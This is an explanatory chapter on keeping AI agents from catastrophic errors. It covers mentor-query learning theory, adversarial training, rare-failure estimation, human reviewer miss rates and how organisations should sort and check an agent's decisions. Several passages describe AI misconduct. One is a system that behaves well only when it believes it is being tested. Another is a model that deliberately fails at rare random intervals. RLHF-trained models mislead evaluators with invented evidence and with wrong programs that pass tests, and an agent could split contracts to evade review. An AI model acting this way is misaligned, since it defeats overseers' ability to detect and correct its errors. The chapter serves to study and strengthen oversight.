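An agent can avoid an irreversible error by getting help before it acts. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how rarely an agent can ask and still be safe. Their agent makes T decisions. For each case, it either acts alone or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. The payoff of each decision is the probability that it avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened already. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through all T decisions safely. If each of a million decisions is 99.9999% safe, that chance is about 37%.

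The agent never observes the payoffs, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Many guarantees in earlier sections allow total regret to grow as long as the average per decision falls. Plaut and colleagues want both total regret and the share of decisions on which the agent asks the mentor to approach zero as T grows.

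The paper first proves that no algorithm can achieve this in general. If the share of cases in which the agent asks the mentor approaches zero, the agent's regret approaches 1 in the worst case. The agent then almost certainly causes a catastrophe, even though the mentor would always have been safe. This holds even if the cases are random and the agent knows all of them in advance.

The proof places each case on a line from 0 to 1 and divides the line into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help identify it in another. Suppose there are a million decisions and 10,000 sections, and the wrong action has a one in 40,000 chance of catastrophe on average. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the right action in at most 1,000 sections. In the others it has to guess,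 so it chooses wrongly about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

The agent can do much better if the mentor follows a rule from a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn. Either the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or it must have finite VC dimension and the cases must not be too concentrated in a few places. For each decision, the algorithm works roughly as follows.

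1. With a small probability, the agent asks the mentor at random. It uses the answer to adjust the weights of the rules in the class, much like the forecaster that sees outcomes only on request.
2. Otherwise, it picks a rule according to the weights and finds out which action that rule recommends.
3. It searches its records for the most similar case in which the mentor took that action. If the case is similar enough, the agent takes the action. If not, it asks.

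The random questions limit how often the agent's choice differs from the mentor's, and the comparison with earlier cases limits how dangerous each difference can be. The total risk is at most the number of differences times the danger of each, and it shrinks as T grows.

If n numbers describe each case, the bound on regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. With one number per case and a million decisions, that is a regret of 1% and 100,000 questions. The agent would also need an enormous amount of computation, since the algorithm may have to keep weights for about 10⁵⁶ rules when the class of rules has a VC dimension of 10. Plaut and colleagues show that safe learning is possible in principle, but they do not provide a usable method and leave open whether a faster algorithm exists.

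The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so if the mentor would sign the ruinous contract, the agent may too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that people should perhaps not use AI at all for a high-stakes task if they cannot find a mentor who is almost always safe.

### Similar cases

The comparison with earlier cases works only under an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call *local generalisation*. Write π(x) for the mentor's action in case x and μ(x, a) for the probability that action a avoids catastrophe there. Then for some constant L and any two cases x and x′,

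|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The right-hand side is L times the distance between the cases. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar case, it adds at most a small risk, and that limit grows with the distance. Some form of this assumption is necessary. Without it, a single departure from the mentor could be fatal, and no algorithm could avoid catastrophe while asking few questions, even when the class of rules has a finite VC dimension.

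Whether the assumption holds depends on how the agent measures similarity. A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of spots on X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a measure that treats size as an ordinary number will wrongly count the two as similar, while a better measure will place them far apart. The agent only needs to tell how far a new case is from the nearest relevant one in its records. It does not need to know L or have a full description of each case.

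That requirement is still hard to meet when someone is trying to deceive the agent. Two invoices may differ only in a few digits of the bank account number, and one of the accounts may belong to a fraudster. Most measures of similarity would place the invoices close together, so the agent would pay both without asking. A fraudster who knows how the agent measures similarity can design an invoice to look familiar. The organisation would need a measure that puts any payment to a new account far from all earlier payments.

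### Errors that change what comes later

An agent can avoid every catastrophe by doing nothing useful, so in the 2025 paper Plaut and colleagues also require their agent to earn rewards. This is difficult because one decision can permanently determine which situations the agent can reach. In their example, called "Heaven or Hell", one action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. An agent that tries to learn by testing both may be left with low rewards permanently.

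Many earlier guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can always recover or that someone resets it regularly. Others compare the agent with a better decision-maker in the same situation. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, since no decision-maker could do better from there. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor in the same place, let each follow its own path, and compare their total rewards.

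Their proof starts with a learner that sees the right answer after every decision. They convert it into one that sees only a random sample of answers, then add the rule of asking about unfamiliar cases, which makes the learner avoid catastrophe. They then show that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in this general setting also earns nearly as much as the mentor, with no further changes. Both the average shortfall in reward and the share of decisions on which the agent asks approach zero, even if the agent never sees the same situation twice.

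The share of questions is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), so it falls very slowly when it takes many numbers to describe a case. Ignoring constants, this gives:

| Numbers describing each case (n) | Share of a million decisions on which the agent asks | Decisions before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

The purchasing agent would take about 270,000 years to make a trillion decisions. A purchase surely has more than five relevant features, so the agent's reviewers could not expect this guarantee to spare them many checks unless a few features account for most of the danger.

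*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies an agent that can hand any decision to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. Kosoy calls a situation a trap if the agent can never make up the reward it loses by entering it. The advisor has to be "sane", meaning it never enters a trap and has at least some small chance of taking the best action.

A sane advisor never takes a fatal action, so any action the advisor might take is safe. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor. It acts alone only if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise it lets the advisor decide, observes the result and updates its beliefs, dropping hypotheses that have become very unlikely.

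For a fixed list of hypotheses, the number of decisions it hands over grows only with the fourth root of the time horizon. Ignoring constants, that is about 32 for a million decisions. But the bounds also grow roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses, the worst-case bound on regret is meaningless until the horizon exceeds about 10¹⁸ decisions.

Kosoy's agent can eventually outperform its advisor, whereas the agent of Plaut and colleagues only approaches its mentor's performance. But Kosoy has to assume a finite number of situations and hypotheses, and her agent must calculate the probability of each hypothesis. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, she writes that the sanity requirement is unrealistic for humans, even in a weaker version that applies only where the advisor is reliable. Her theory assumes an advisor who can already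 avoid any catastrophe, so it is unsuitable for an AI system that is supposed to help people prevent one.

### Judging invented cases first

Each of these agents has to wait for an answer when it is unsure. Christiano has proposed that people instead judge invented cases before the agent does anything. He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people will not let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian.

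In his model, an agent goes through a series of episodes. Each produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, along with a reward. An oracle, which could be a human analyst, can judge whether any transcript, including one that never happened, is catastrophic. The oracle is available during training but cannot help while the agent is acting. The oracle should call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible enough that people could expect the agent to handle them.

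If the oracle could answer unlimited questions, developers could "harden" any competent learner with a simple loop before each real episode.

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and show the transcripts to the oracle.
2. If any transcript is catastrophic, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and go back to the first step.
3. If none is, let the agent act.

The loop must end because each catastrophic transcript corrects a mistake, and a competent learner makes only a limited number of mistakes before it finds a policy that avoids catastrophe. This limit plays the same role as the correction count, M, but the bad decisions in the hardening loop happen only in invented environments.

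The first step is the difficult one. If a supplier's page has 100 yes-or-no features, about 10³⁰ pages are possible. A computer that tested a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. A real agent also sees a sequence of pages and prices, which multiplies the possibilities further.

*Adversarial training* replaces the full search with a second learner, the adversary, which plays the part of the environment and tries to provoke a catastrophe. Each time it succeeds, the agent receives a reward of −1 and the adversary +1, and the search starts again. Each time it fails, the adversary receives −1. After a set number of failures in a row, the agent goes on to a real episode. Developers hope that if the adversary cannot provoke a catastrophe, none will occur in real episodes.

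If the adversary keeps failing, developers learn that it rarely succeeds, but they learn nothing about fraudulent pages that it would never produce. Christiano sees serious problems with adversarial training and doubts that it can work alone, though he thinks developers could combine it with other methods.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the model makes the strong assumption that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. Suppose the environment can do anything a computer could simulate, and the oracle judges only by results. Then any disaster the oracle would recognise occurs in some environment whatever the agent does, so no policy is safe. Either the environment must have limits, or the oracle must judge the agent's decisions by what the agent could have known. For example, if a supplier's factory burns down after the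 agent pays for a year's stock, the oracle would need to consider whether the agent ignored a warning, because judging by the loss alone would condemn a sensible purchase.

### Guessing where the catastrophes are

The search is much easier if developers have a rough idea of where to look. *Online Learning 2* describes a proposal by Jessica Taylor in which the learner tests its options in a safe exploration phase before choosing one for real use. Ordinary testing takes a very long time if catastrophes are rare. Taylor's learner instead draws test cases from its own guess about which inputs are dangerous. The guess needs only a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives every dangerous input at least a fixed fraction of that input's probability among actual catastrophes. The number of tests then depends on this fraction rather than on how rare catastrophes are.

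Suppose the purchasing agent would sign a ruinous contract once in a million decisions. The reviewers suspect that such contracts involve new suppliers and unusual payment terms, so they invent test cases with those features. If one in 100 of these cases triggers the error, 299 tests give them a 95% chance of finding it. They would need about three million tests on ordinary purchases to have the same chance.

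But if their guess leaves out the kind of contract that deceives the agent, no amount of testing will reveal the error. According to the post, finding a guess with a grain of truth for every option and every input may be very hard, and failures during exploration are harmless only if the system cannot escape from the simulation.

### An early experiment

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried the approach with human adversaries. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. The researchers treated any sentence that introduced a new injury as a catastrophe, and trained a classifier to reject such sentences. They chose injuries as a stand-in because people without special training could recognise them.

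The researchers started with 166,210 labelled examples and attacked the classifier in three rounds, training it on the results each time. In the first round, contractors wrote sentences that described an injury but that the classifier failed to flag. Next, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those sentences. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements. The three rounds produced nearly 19,000 training examples.

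Before adversarial training, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find an error in the classifier with the tool and 20 minutes without it. Afterwards they took 26 and 44 minutes. The errors they found were also less blatant, and more often involved an injury that the text only implied. But at 26 minutes each, one person with the tool could still find about 18 in a working day.

On ordinary sentences, the classifier missed 2 injuries out of 2,447 both before and after the adversarial training. To get the number that low, the researchers set it to also reject about a quarter of harmless text, which did not noticeably reduce the quality of the stories. The test was too small to show very high reliability, because even no misses in 2,447 injuries would have shown only that the classifier missed fewer than about one in 800.

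Daniel Ziegler later told Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped for several more nines of reliability. Adversarial training did not measurably improve the classifier on ordinary text, and he thought other kinds of attack would probably still succeed. Today's models are far more capable than the ones in this experiment, so its numbers are mainly of historical interest. Success is still hard to measure, because a longer search for errors may mean either that fewer exist or that the searchers are looking in the wrong places.

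Ziegler also described a system that deliberately fails at random, so rarely that developers are unlikely to see a failure in training. If the rate were one in ten million, 100,000 tests would have a 1% chance of revealing a failure, while a year of purchases would have a 31% chance of including at least one.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Testers cannot count on seeing a failure this rare, but they may be able to estimate its probability from the structure of the network. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes this approach, which does not require finding an input that makes the network fail. Suppose that an action is catastrophic only if 20 features inside the network are all active at once, and each is active in one case out of 100. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small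 to measure by sampling.

One version of the method describes the possible inputs as a probability distribution and follows it through the network, approximating the activity at each layer by a simple distribution, such as a multivariate normal. The last layer gives the probability that a detector would judge the action catastrophic.

The Center also sees this as a way to detect a system that behaves well only when it believes someone is testing it. Such a system will occasionally misjudge whether it is being tested, so it will have a higher probability of catastrophe than an honest system, which would be very unlikely to hit on a complex harmful plan by accident. A rough estimate of that probability would be enough to reveal the difference.

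The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the features are independent. If a single unusual input activated all 20 features together, the true probability could be as high as one in 100. The Center also does not yet know how to build the detector. In its experiments, these methods had not done better than *importance sampling*, an older technique that samples rare events more often than they occur and then corrects for the difference.

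*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compares the two approaches on small language models. On average, importance sampling had lower errors than a method that models the network's internal activity. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) examines events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. In each event, the model ranks one particular word or word fragment as the most likely to come next, which is much easier to define than a ruinous purchase.

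Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to harmful answers. They first show that testing a model only once on each request can be misleading. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. With one attempt at each request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. After 10,000 attempts at each, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

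They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, which lets them estimate such probabilities with fewer attempts. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model gives it once in ten. Each occurrence then counts as 0.001. In 500 attempts, the altered model gives the answer about 50 times, while the original would probably never give it. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer attempts than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates.

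The altered model has to fail in the same ways as the original, because if it rarely produces some kind of harm, the estimate will usually be too low. An automated judge also labels the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000 and the true rate of harmful answers were one in 10,000, its false alarms would outnumber the harmful answers by about ten to one. Angell and colleagues found that harmless changes to the wording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

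Jones, Tong and colleagues address this variation between requests in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each request in a test set, they estimate the probability that the model misbehaves, even if it never does so in the test. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of requests. Q(n) is the probability of misbehavior that only one request in n exceeds, and they find that −log Q(n) tends to follow a power law in n. They fit this law to the ten requests with the highest estimated probabilities and extrapolate it to larger numbers of requests.

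For example, suppose one request in 100 has at least a one in nine million chance of causing misbehaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a one in 3,000 chance. Between the two, −log Q halves from 16 to 8. If it halves again with each further factor of ten, one request in 10,000 will have at least a one in 55 chance, and one in 100,000 at least a one in seven chance. The system might look safe in a test with 1,000 requests, but a much larger deployment would almost certainly include a request that often causes misbehaviour.

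Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. Their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many requests as the test. They did not study what happens when the kinds of requests change, and they note that adversaries may adapt to the model.

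For the purchasing agent, a forecast from 1,000 test purchases could cover about a million purchases, or 100 days of buying. It would assume that suppliers behave as they did in the test, and a new kind of fraud would break that assumption. Such forecasts are more useful for ruling an agent out than for approving it, because a low estimate of the risk may only mean that the test did not include the dangerous cases.

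### Sorting decisions

An organisation can decide how to treat each kind of decision as follows.

1. If it can bear the harm from all the bad decisions likely to occur before a correction takes effect, it lets the agent act and checks a random sample afterwards, at a rate of at least 1/(B/M − s·k).
2. If it cannot bear that harm, but a reviewer can reliably recognise a bad decision beforehand, a reviewer approves every decision of that kind before it takes effect.
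3. If a reviewer cannot do so reliably, or has no time to, the organisation forbids the agent to make the decision at all.

| Decision | Can the organisation bear the errors? | Can a reviewer judge it in time? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer paper from a known supplier | Yes | Not needed | Check a sample afterwards |
| £500,000 to a new bank account | No | Yes, by phoning the supplier | Review before acting |
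| A loan secured on all the organisation's assets | No | Not reliably | Forbid |

Review does not remove all the risk. Suppose the agent proposes n such decisions a year, a fraction ε of them are ruinous, and reviewers miss a fraction m of the ruinous ones. The organisation should then expect n·ε·m ruinous decisions a year. With two large contracts a day, one in 10,000 of them ruinous, the yearly chance of ruin is about 0.7% if reviewers miss a tenth of the ruinous ones and about 3.6% if they miss half. An organisation that accepts at most a 1% yearly chance of ruin could allow the contracts in the first case but would have to forbid them in the second. Given how often Anthropic's testers approved plainly dangerous commands, the organisation should measure m by including invented ruinous contracts among the real ones.

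The organisation should sort decisions by facts that the agent cannot misstate, such as the amount, the receiving account and the length of the contract. If the approval model did the sorting, the error that made a ruinous contract look acceptable could also make it look routine, and no reviewer would see the contract. The limits should apply to related purchases together, so that the agent cannot avoid review by splitting a contract into small orders. Any kind of decision that nobody has sorted yet should wait for a reviewer.

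The agent can add decisions to the reviewers' list by asking for help with unfamiliar cases. The organisation should not remove decisions from the list because the agent didn't ask for help, unless it has good evidence that cases which look alike to the agent are equally safe. A long record without a disaster is not enough evidence. After a year with two contracts a day and no ruinous one, the organisation could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 240 is ruinous, which could still mean three a year.

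## When the human checker is wrong

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer who rates a bad purchase always recognises it. Suppose instead that reviewers miss each bad purchase with probability m, whatever they have missed before. A bad purchase then leads to a correction only if someone checks it and notices the problem, which has probability p(1 − m). This *effective check rate* replaces p in the earlier formulas, so each mistake costs about

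1/(p(1 − m)) + s·k

bad decisions. At a check rate of 1% and a miss rate of 30%, with no delay, each mistake leads to about 143 bad purchases instead of 100. With ten corrections, a budget of 5,000 bad purchases, a trigger share of 1% and a day's delay, the purchasing agent needs 36 checks a day instead of 25.

Missed errors also weaken the evidence from a clean sample. If the checker misses 30% of errors, finding none in 3,000 checks shows only that the error rate is below 0.14%, instead of below 0.1% with a checker who misses nothing.

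If a fraudulent page deceives reviewers every time, m is 1 and the effective rate is zero no matter how many purchases they check, because each check only confirms the error.

### Rare errors are easy to overlook

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the same pattern in searches of luggage X-rays, medical images and road scenes.

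Experts at work also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Another difference was that the radiologists knew the laboratory session was an experiment, but Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, if anything.

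The effect can be much larger for very rare targets. Players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. At a check rate of 1%, those detection rates would mean 109 bad decisions per mistake for the more common items and 370 for the rarest.

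Judging a purchase order is different from spotting a gun in an X-ray, so these percentages may not apply to purchase orders. But the purchasing agent's reviewers may also see a bad purchase only once every ten days. As corrections remove the common errors, bad purchases become rarer, and reviewers may become more likely to miss them.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of these misses to lapses of attention, based on tests of 60 people. Simple remedies have had little success. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) review earlier attempts and report that the effect persisted when researchers made people wait before answering, filmed them, or showed them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at.

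### Whether a second check would help

The formula for the effective check rate assumes that missing one fraudulent purchase doesn't change a reviewer's chance of noticing the next. An average miss rate cannot show whether this is true. Each row of the table has an average miss rate of 30% and a check rate of 1%.

| How the misses are spread over errors | Average bad purchases per error |
|---|---|
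| Reviewers miss every error 30% of the time | 143 |
| They miss half the errors 10% of the time and half 50% of the time | 156 |
| They never miss half the errors and miss the rest 60% of the time | 175 |
| They never miss 70% of the errors and always miss the other 30% | no limit |

The evidence on which row is closest to reality is mixed. In a simple search for a letter T among Ls, people miss 5% to 10% of targets. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) cites earlier work showing that these misses are mostly random, so missing a target once barely changes the chance of missing it on a second look. But *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports that when displays contained two different kinds of target, people missed the same one on both viewings in 12.8% of displays, compared with 6.8% expected by chance.

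The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study fell somewhere in between. Of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work, all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. Some of the cancers were consistently harder to see than others.

If misses are random, an organisation can compensate with larger penalties. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection, an idea it traces to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. In the earlier example, a checked exploit had to score −29 to be no more attractive than an honest purchase. With a miss rate of 30%, the score has to be about −42. At a miss rate of 100%, no penalty works because nobody ever imposes it.

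The organisation has to make this adjustment deliberately. The corrected score described earlier lowers an exploit's average score to the average rating reviewers give it. If reviewers wrongly approve the exploit 30% of the time, it averages 0.3, well below the 0.7 for an honest purchase. If they approve it 80% of the time, it averages 0.8, and training favours the exploit even though the reviewers' mistakes are random.

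### Planting known errors

An organisation can measure m by mixing invented bad purchases with the real ones and counting how many of the invented ones reviewers approve. Airports do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which Becker and colleagues describe. It adds a picture of a weapon or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners who spot it learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall too low must retrain.

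If the purchasing agent's reviewers check 100 purchases a day and five of them are planted, they will rate 150 planted purchases in 30 days. If they miss 30% of these, the 95% margin of error on that rate is about 7 percentage points. The organisation should leave planted purchases out of its estimate of the real error rate, since it chose how many to include.

Planted errors may also make reviewers more alert, though mainly to errors of the same kind. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, students searched for a rare T or a rare O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, the students became better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that planted targets drew people's gaze towards similar shapes but did not make them inspect more of the display. Planting last year's frauds may therefore not help reviewers detect a new kind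 of fraud, and may lead to an underestimate of how often they would miss it.

Planting errors may make reviewers more alert but still reduce the number of real errors they catch, because checking the planted ones takes time. In the eye-tracking experiment, planted targets raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%, but they made up a quarter of all trials. A reviewer who spent a quarter of a fixed number of checks on planted errors would catch about 57 (0.75 × 75.6) of every 100 bad purchases they could otherwise have checked, instead of 68. At these detection rates, the reviewer would catch more bad purchases only if planted errors took up less than about 10% of the checks, and fewer planted errors would probably improve detection less. Measuring m is a better reason to plant errors.

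Reviewers who expect more errors may also reject more good purchases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared one reader who received many planted targets with a pair of readers who received none. Planting targets increased both correct detections and false alarms, but did not convincingly improve people's ability to tell targets from everything else. When errors are rare, false rejections can far outnumber correct ones. If one purchase in 1,000 is bad, and reviewers miss 30% of bad purchases but wrongly reject 1% of good ones, they make about 14 false rejections for every correct one. At that rate, 100 checks a day would produce only about one rejection, so a second reviewer can look at each rejection before the approval model learns from it.

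The relevant miss rate is for decisions that the approval model also gets wrong. Anthropic's test of 1,053 paid testers, described earlier, allows a rough estimate. Its classifier blocked 937 of the planted dangerous commands, and the testers blocked 137 of these, or 15%. Of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, the testers blocked only six, or 5%. If they had been checking 1% of the classifier's decisions, each mistake would have led to about 1,900 bad decisions before a tester caught it. Using their overall detection rate of 13.6% would have put that number at about 740. The 5% figure is based on only six blocked commands, and trained reviewers might do much better than these testers, who were approving steps in their own work. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will notice what a model overlooks.

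### How often people review agents in practice

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy examined almost a million actions by agents using its models through its public API. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of these actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude, Anthropic's own model, judged each action individually, without seeing what happened elsewhere in the customer's system.

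People were involved in 73% of actions, but they may have checked fewer, because involvement can mean clicking "approve" without reading. If they detected dangerous actions at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, requiring approval for 73% of actions would stop only about 10% of the dangerous ones. People were also involved in 67% of actions on complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest, so the reviewed actions are not representative of the rest. When a person does block an action, the approval model learns from that decision only if someone records the rating and uses it.

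Interruptions have similar limits. When people interrupt Claude Code, they supply missing context or a correction only 32% of the time. Other interruptions happen because the agent is slow or the user wants to take over. Experienced users interrupt in about 9% of turns, so if the same proportion applies to them, they correct the agent in about 3% of turns. They choose those turns because something looks wrong, so an error that looks fine to them is much less likely to be corrected.

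People check some things more carefully than others. According to Anthropic's announcement of its automated classifier, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its requests for permission. Many of those rejections probably concern preference rather than danger, but a plan gives the reader more to judge than a permission request does.

None of these figures shows whether oversight is above the minimum rate. That depends on how many corrections the system still needs and how much harm its users can accept, and the usage data contain neither.

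### An overseer who knows less than the system

Some errors persist because the reviewer lacks information the system has. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes this problem formally. An agent proposes an action y and receives a reward B(y) from an overseer, who wants it to maximise the true value U(y). The incentive is right if B(y) is an "efficient" estimate of U(y) relative to the agent, meaning the agent cannot predict the direction of the overseer's errors. If it can, it gets a higher reward by choosing actions the overseer overrates.

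An overseer can misjudge an action even when they are more intelligent than the agent. Someone who asks for an original picture may not recognise a copy of one that only the agent has seen. Christiano therefore asks for an overseer who can work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. Seeing the same data as the agent is not enough, because a guard who can watch every bit that crosses a network may still not recognise an attack. A purchasing agent trained on millions of purchases may have learned which suppliers never deliver, but a reviewer who sees only a supplier's convincing page may approve the order.

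Wei Dai suggested to Christiano that the overseer could give low ratings to actions it does not understand, or ask the agent for an explanation. Christiano replied that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, so a system limited to actions its overseer understands would lose out to less restricted ones. He also saw no argument that rewarding an agent for convincing explanations would give it the right incentive. Overseers also cannot easily tell which actions they understand, since any action has consequences that nobody has thought of.

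Dai's first suggestion is more practical for the purchasing agent than for the very capable systems that Christiano has in mind. If the organisation rejects every large contract that reviewers cannot explain, it will miss some bargains, but it can probably accept that loss. However, the rule does not protect against a fraud that reviewers wrongly believe they understand.

### Training that makes reviewers worse

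Training on human approval can create such errors without anyone intending it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter language models to answer questions about long passages and argue for their answers, and to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models fitted to human judgements, one specific to the task and one general. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest available tests, which imitated how people in a pilot study had checked programs.

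The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge answers from before and after training. Readers had three minutes for each answer and students had ten. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The table shows how often people approved wrong answers (the miss rate), and what each miss rate would mean at a check rate of 1% if misses were random.

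| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training | Bad decisions per mistake before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 169 | 287 |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 188 | 336 |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 142 | 192 |

The programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators were not simply trying less hard. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the programmers wrote. On the questions, the trained model cited invented or selective evidence more convincingly and contradicted itself less. A version trained on true correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

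People approved 41.0% of wrong answers to the questions before training and 65.1% after it. If reviewers' errors are independent, a majority vote approves more wrong answers than a single reviewer does once that rate is above 50%. With three reviewers, the majority approves 37% of wrong answers at the original rate and 72% at the later one. Requiring all three to approve would reduce the 72% to 28%, but would also reject more good answers.

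The models are small by current standards, and the reward for programs only simulated human judgement. The three-minute limit was also too short for reading a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) carefully. People without time limits had established the correct answers, so it was possible for humans to detect the errors. An organisation that measures m should still repeat the measurement after each round of training, and plant errors made by the current system. Planting errors from before training would have given a miss rate of 41% when the real one was 65%.

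Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity to identify flawed programs. It had been almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write such programs, but it did little better than chance on the model they studied. They recommend more work on helping evaluators, for example with AI-written critiques or test cases, and note that few researchers had tested such aids on misleading errors.

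### Many quick checks or fewer careful ones

The purchasing agent's reviewers have ten hours a day, enough for 100 six-minute checks or ten one-hour checks. An hour gives them time to phone the supplier, compare bank details and look up who owns the company. The detection rates in this table are assumptions that illustrate the choice between short and long checks.

| Kind of error | Caught in six minutes | Caught in an hour | Bad purchases per error, 100 quick checks | Ten careful checks | 50 quick and five careful |
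|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overpriced paper | 70% | 95% | 143 | 1,053 | 252 |
| Altered bank account | 5% | 90% | 2,000 | 1,111 | 1,429 |
| Fake company with convincing records | 0% | 50% | no limit | 2,000 | 4,000 |

A check that takes ten times as long is better against a given error only if it is more than ten times as likely to catch it. If a quick check catches even 10% of cases, an hour-long check cannot do better. Random misses are therefore a reason to make more checks, not slower ones. The same reasoning applies to using two reviewers for each purchase. Even if their misses are independent, two people who each miss 30% catch 91% of bad purchases between them, but they can check only half as many. They catch fewer in total than if they worked separately. (A large contract that needs approval before signing is different, because the organisation already reviews every one and only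 the miss rate can improve.)

Careful checks are worth the extra time for errors that quick checks almost never catch. Suppose the approval model has eight errors like the overpriced paper and one of each other kind. If reviewers do only careful checks, there are about 11,500 bad purchases. If they split their time evenly between careful and quick checks, there are about 7,400. If they do only quick checks, purchases from the fake company continue indefinitely.

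Careful checks also have to bring in new information. Chen and Howe note that making people search longer did not reduce misses in difficult searches. Likewise, an hour spent rereading a forged page may be no better than six minutes. Reviewers should choose purchases for careful checks at random, including ones that have already passed a quick check. Purchases that pass a quick check but fail a careful one show which errors the quick checks have been confirming.
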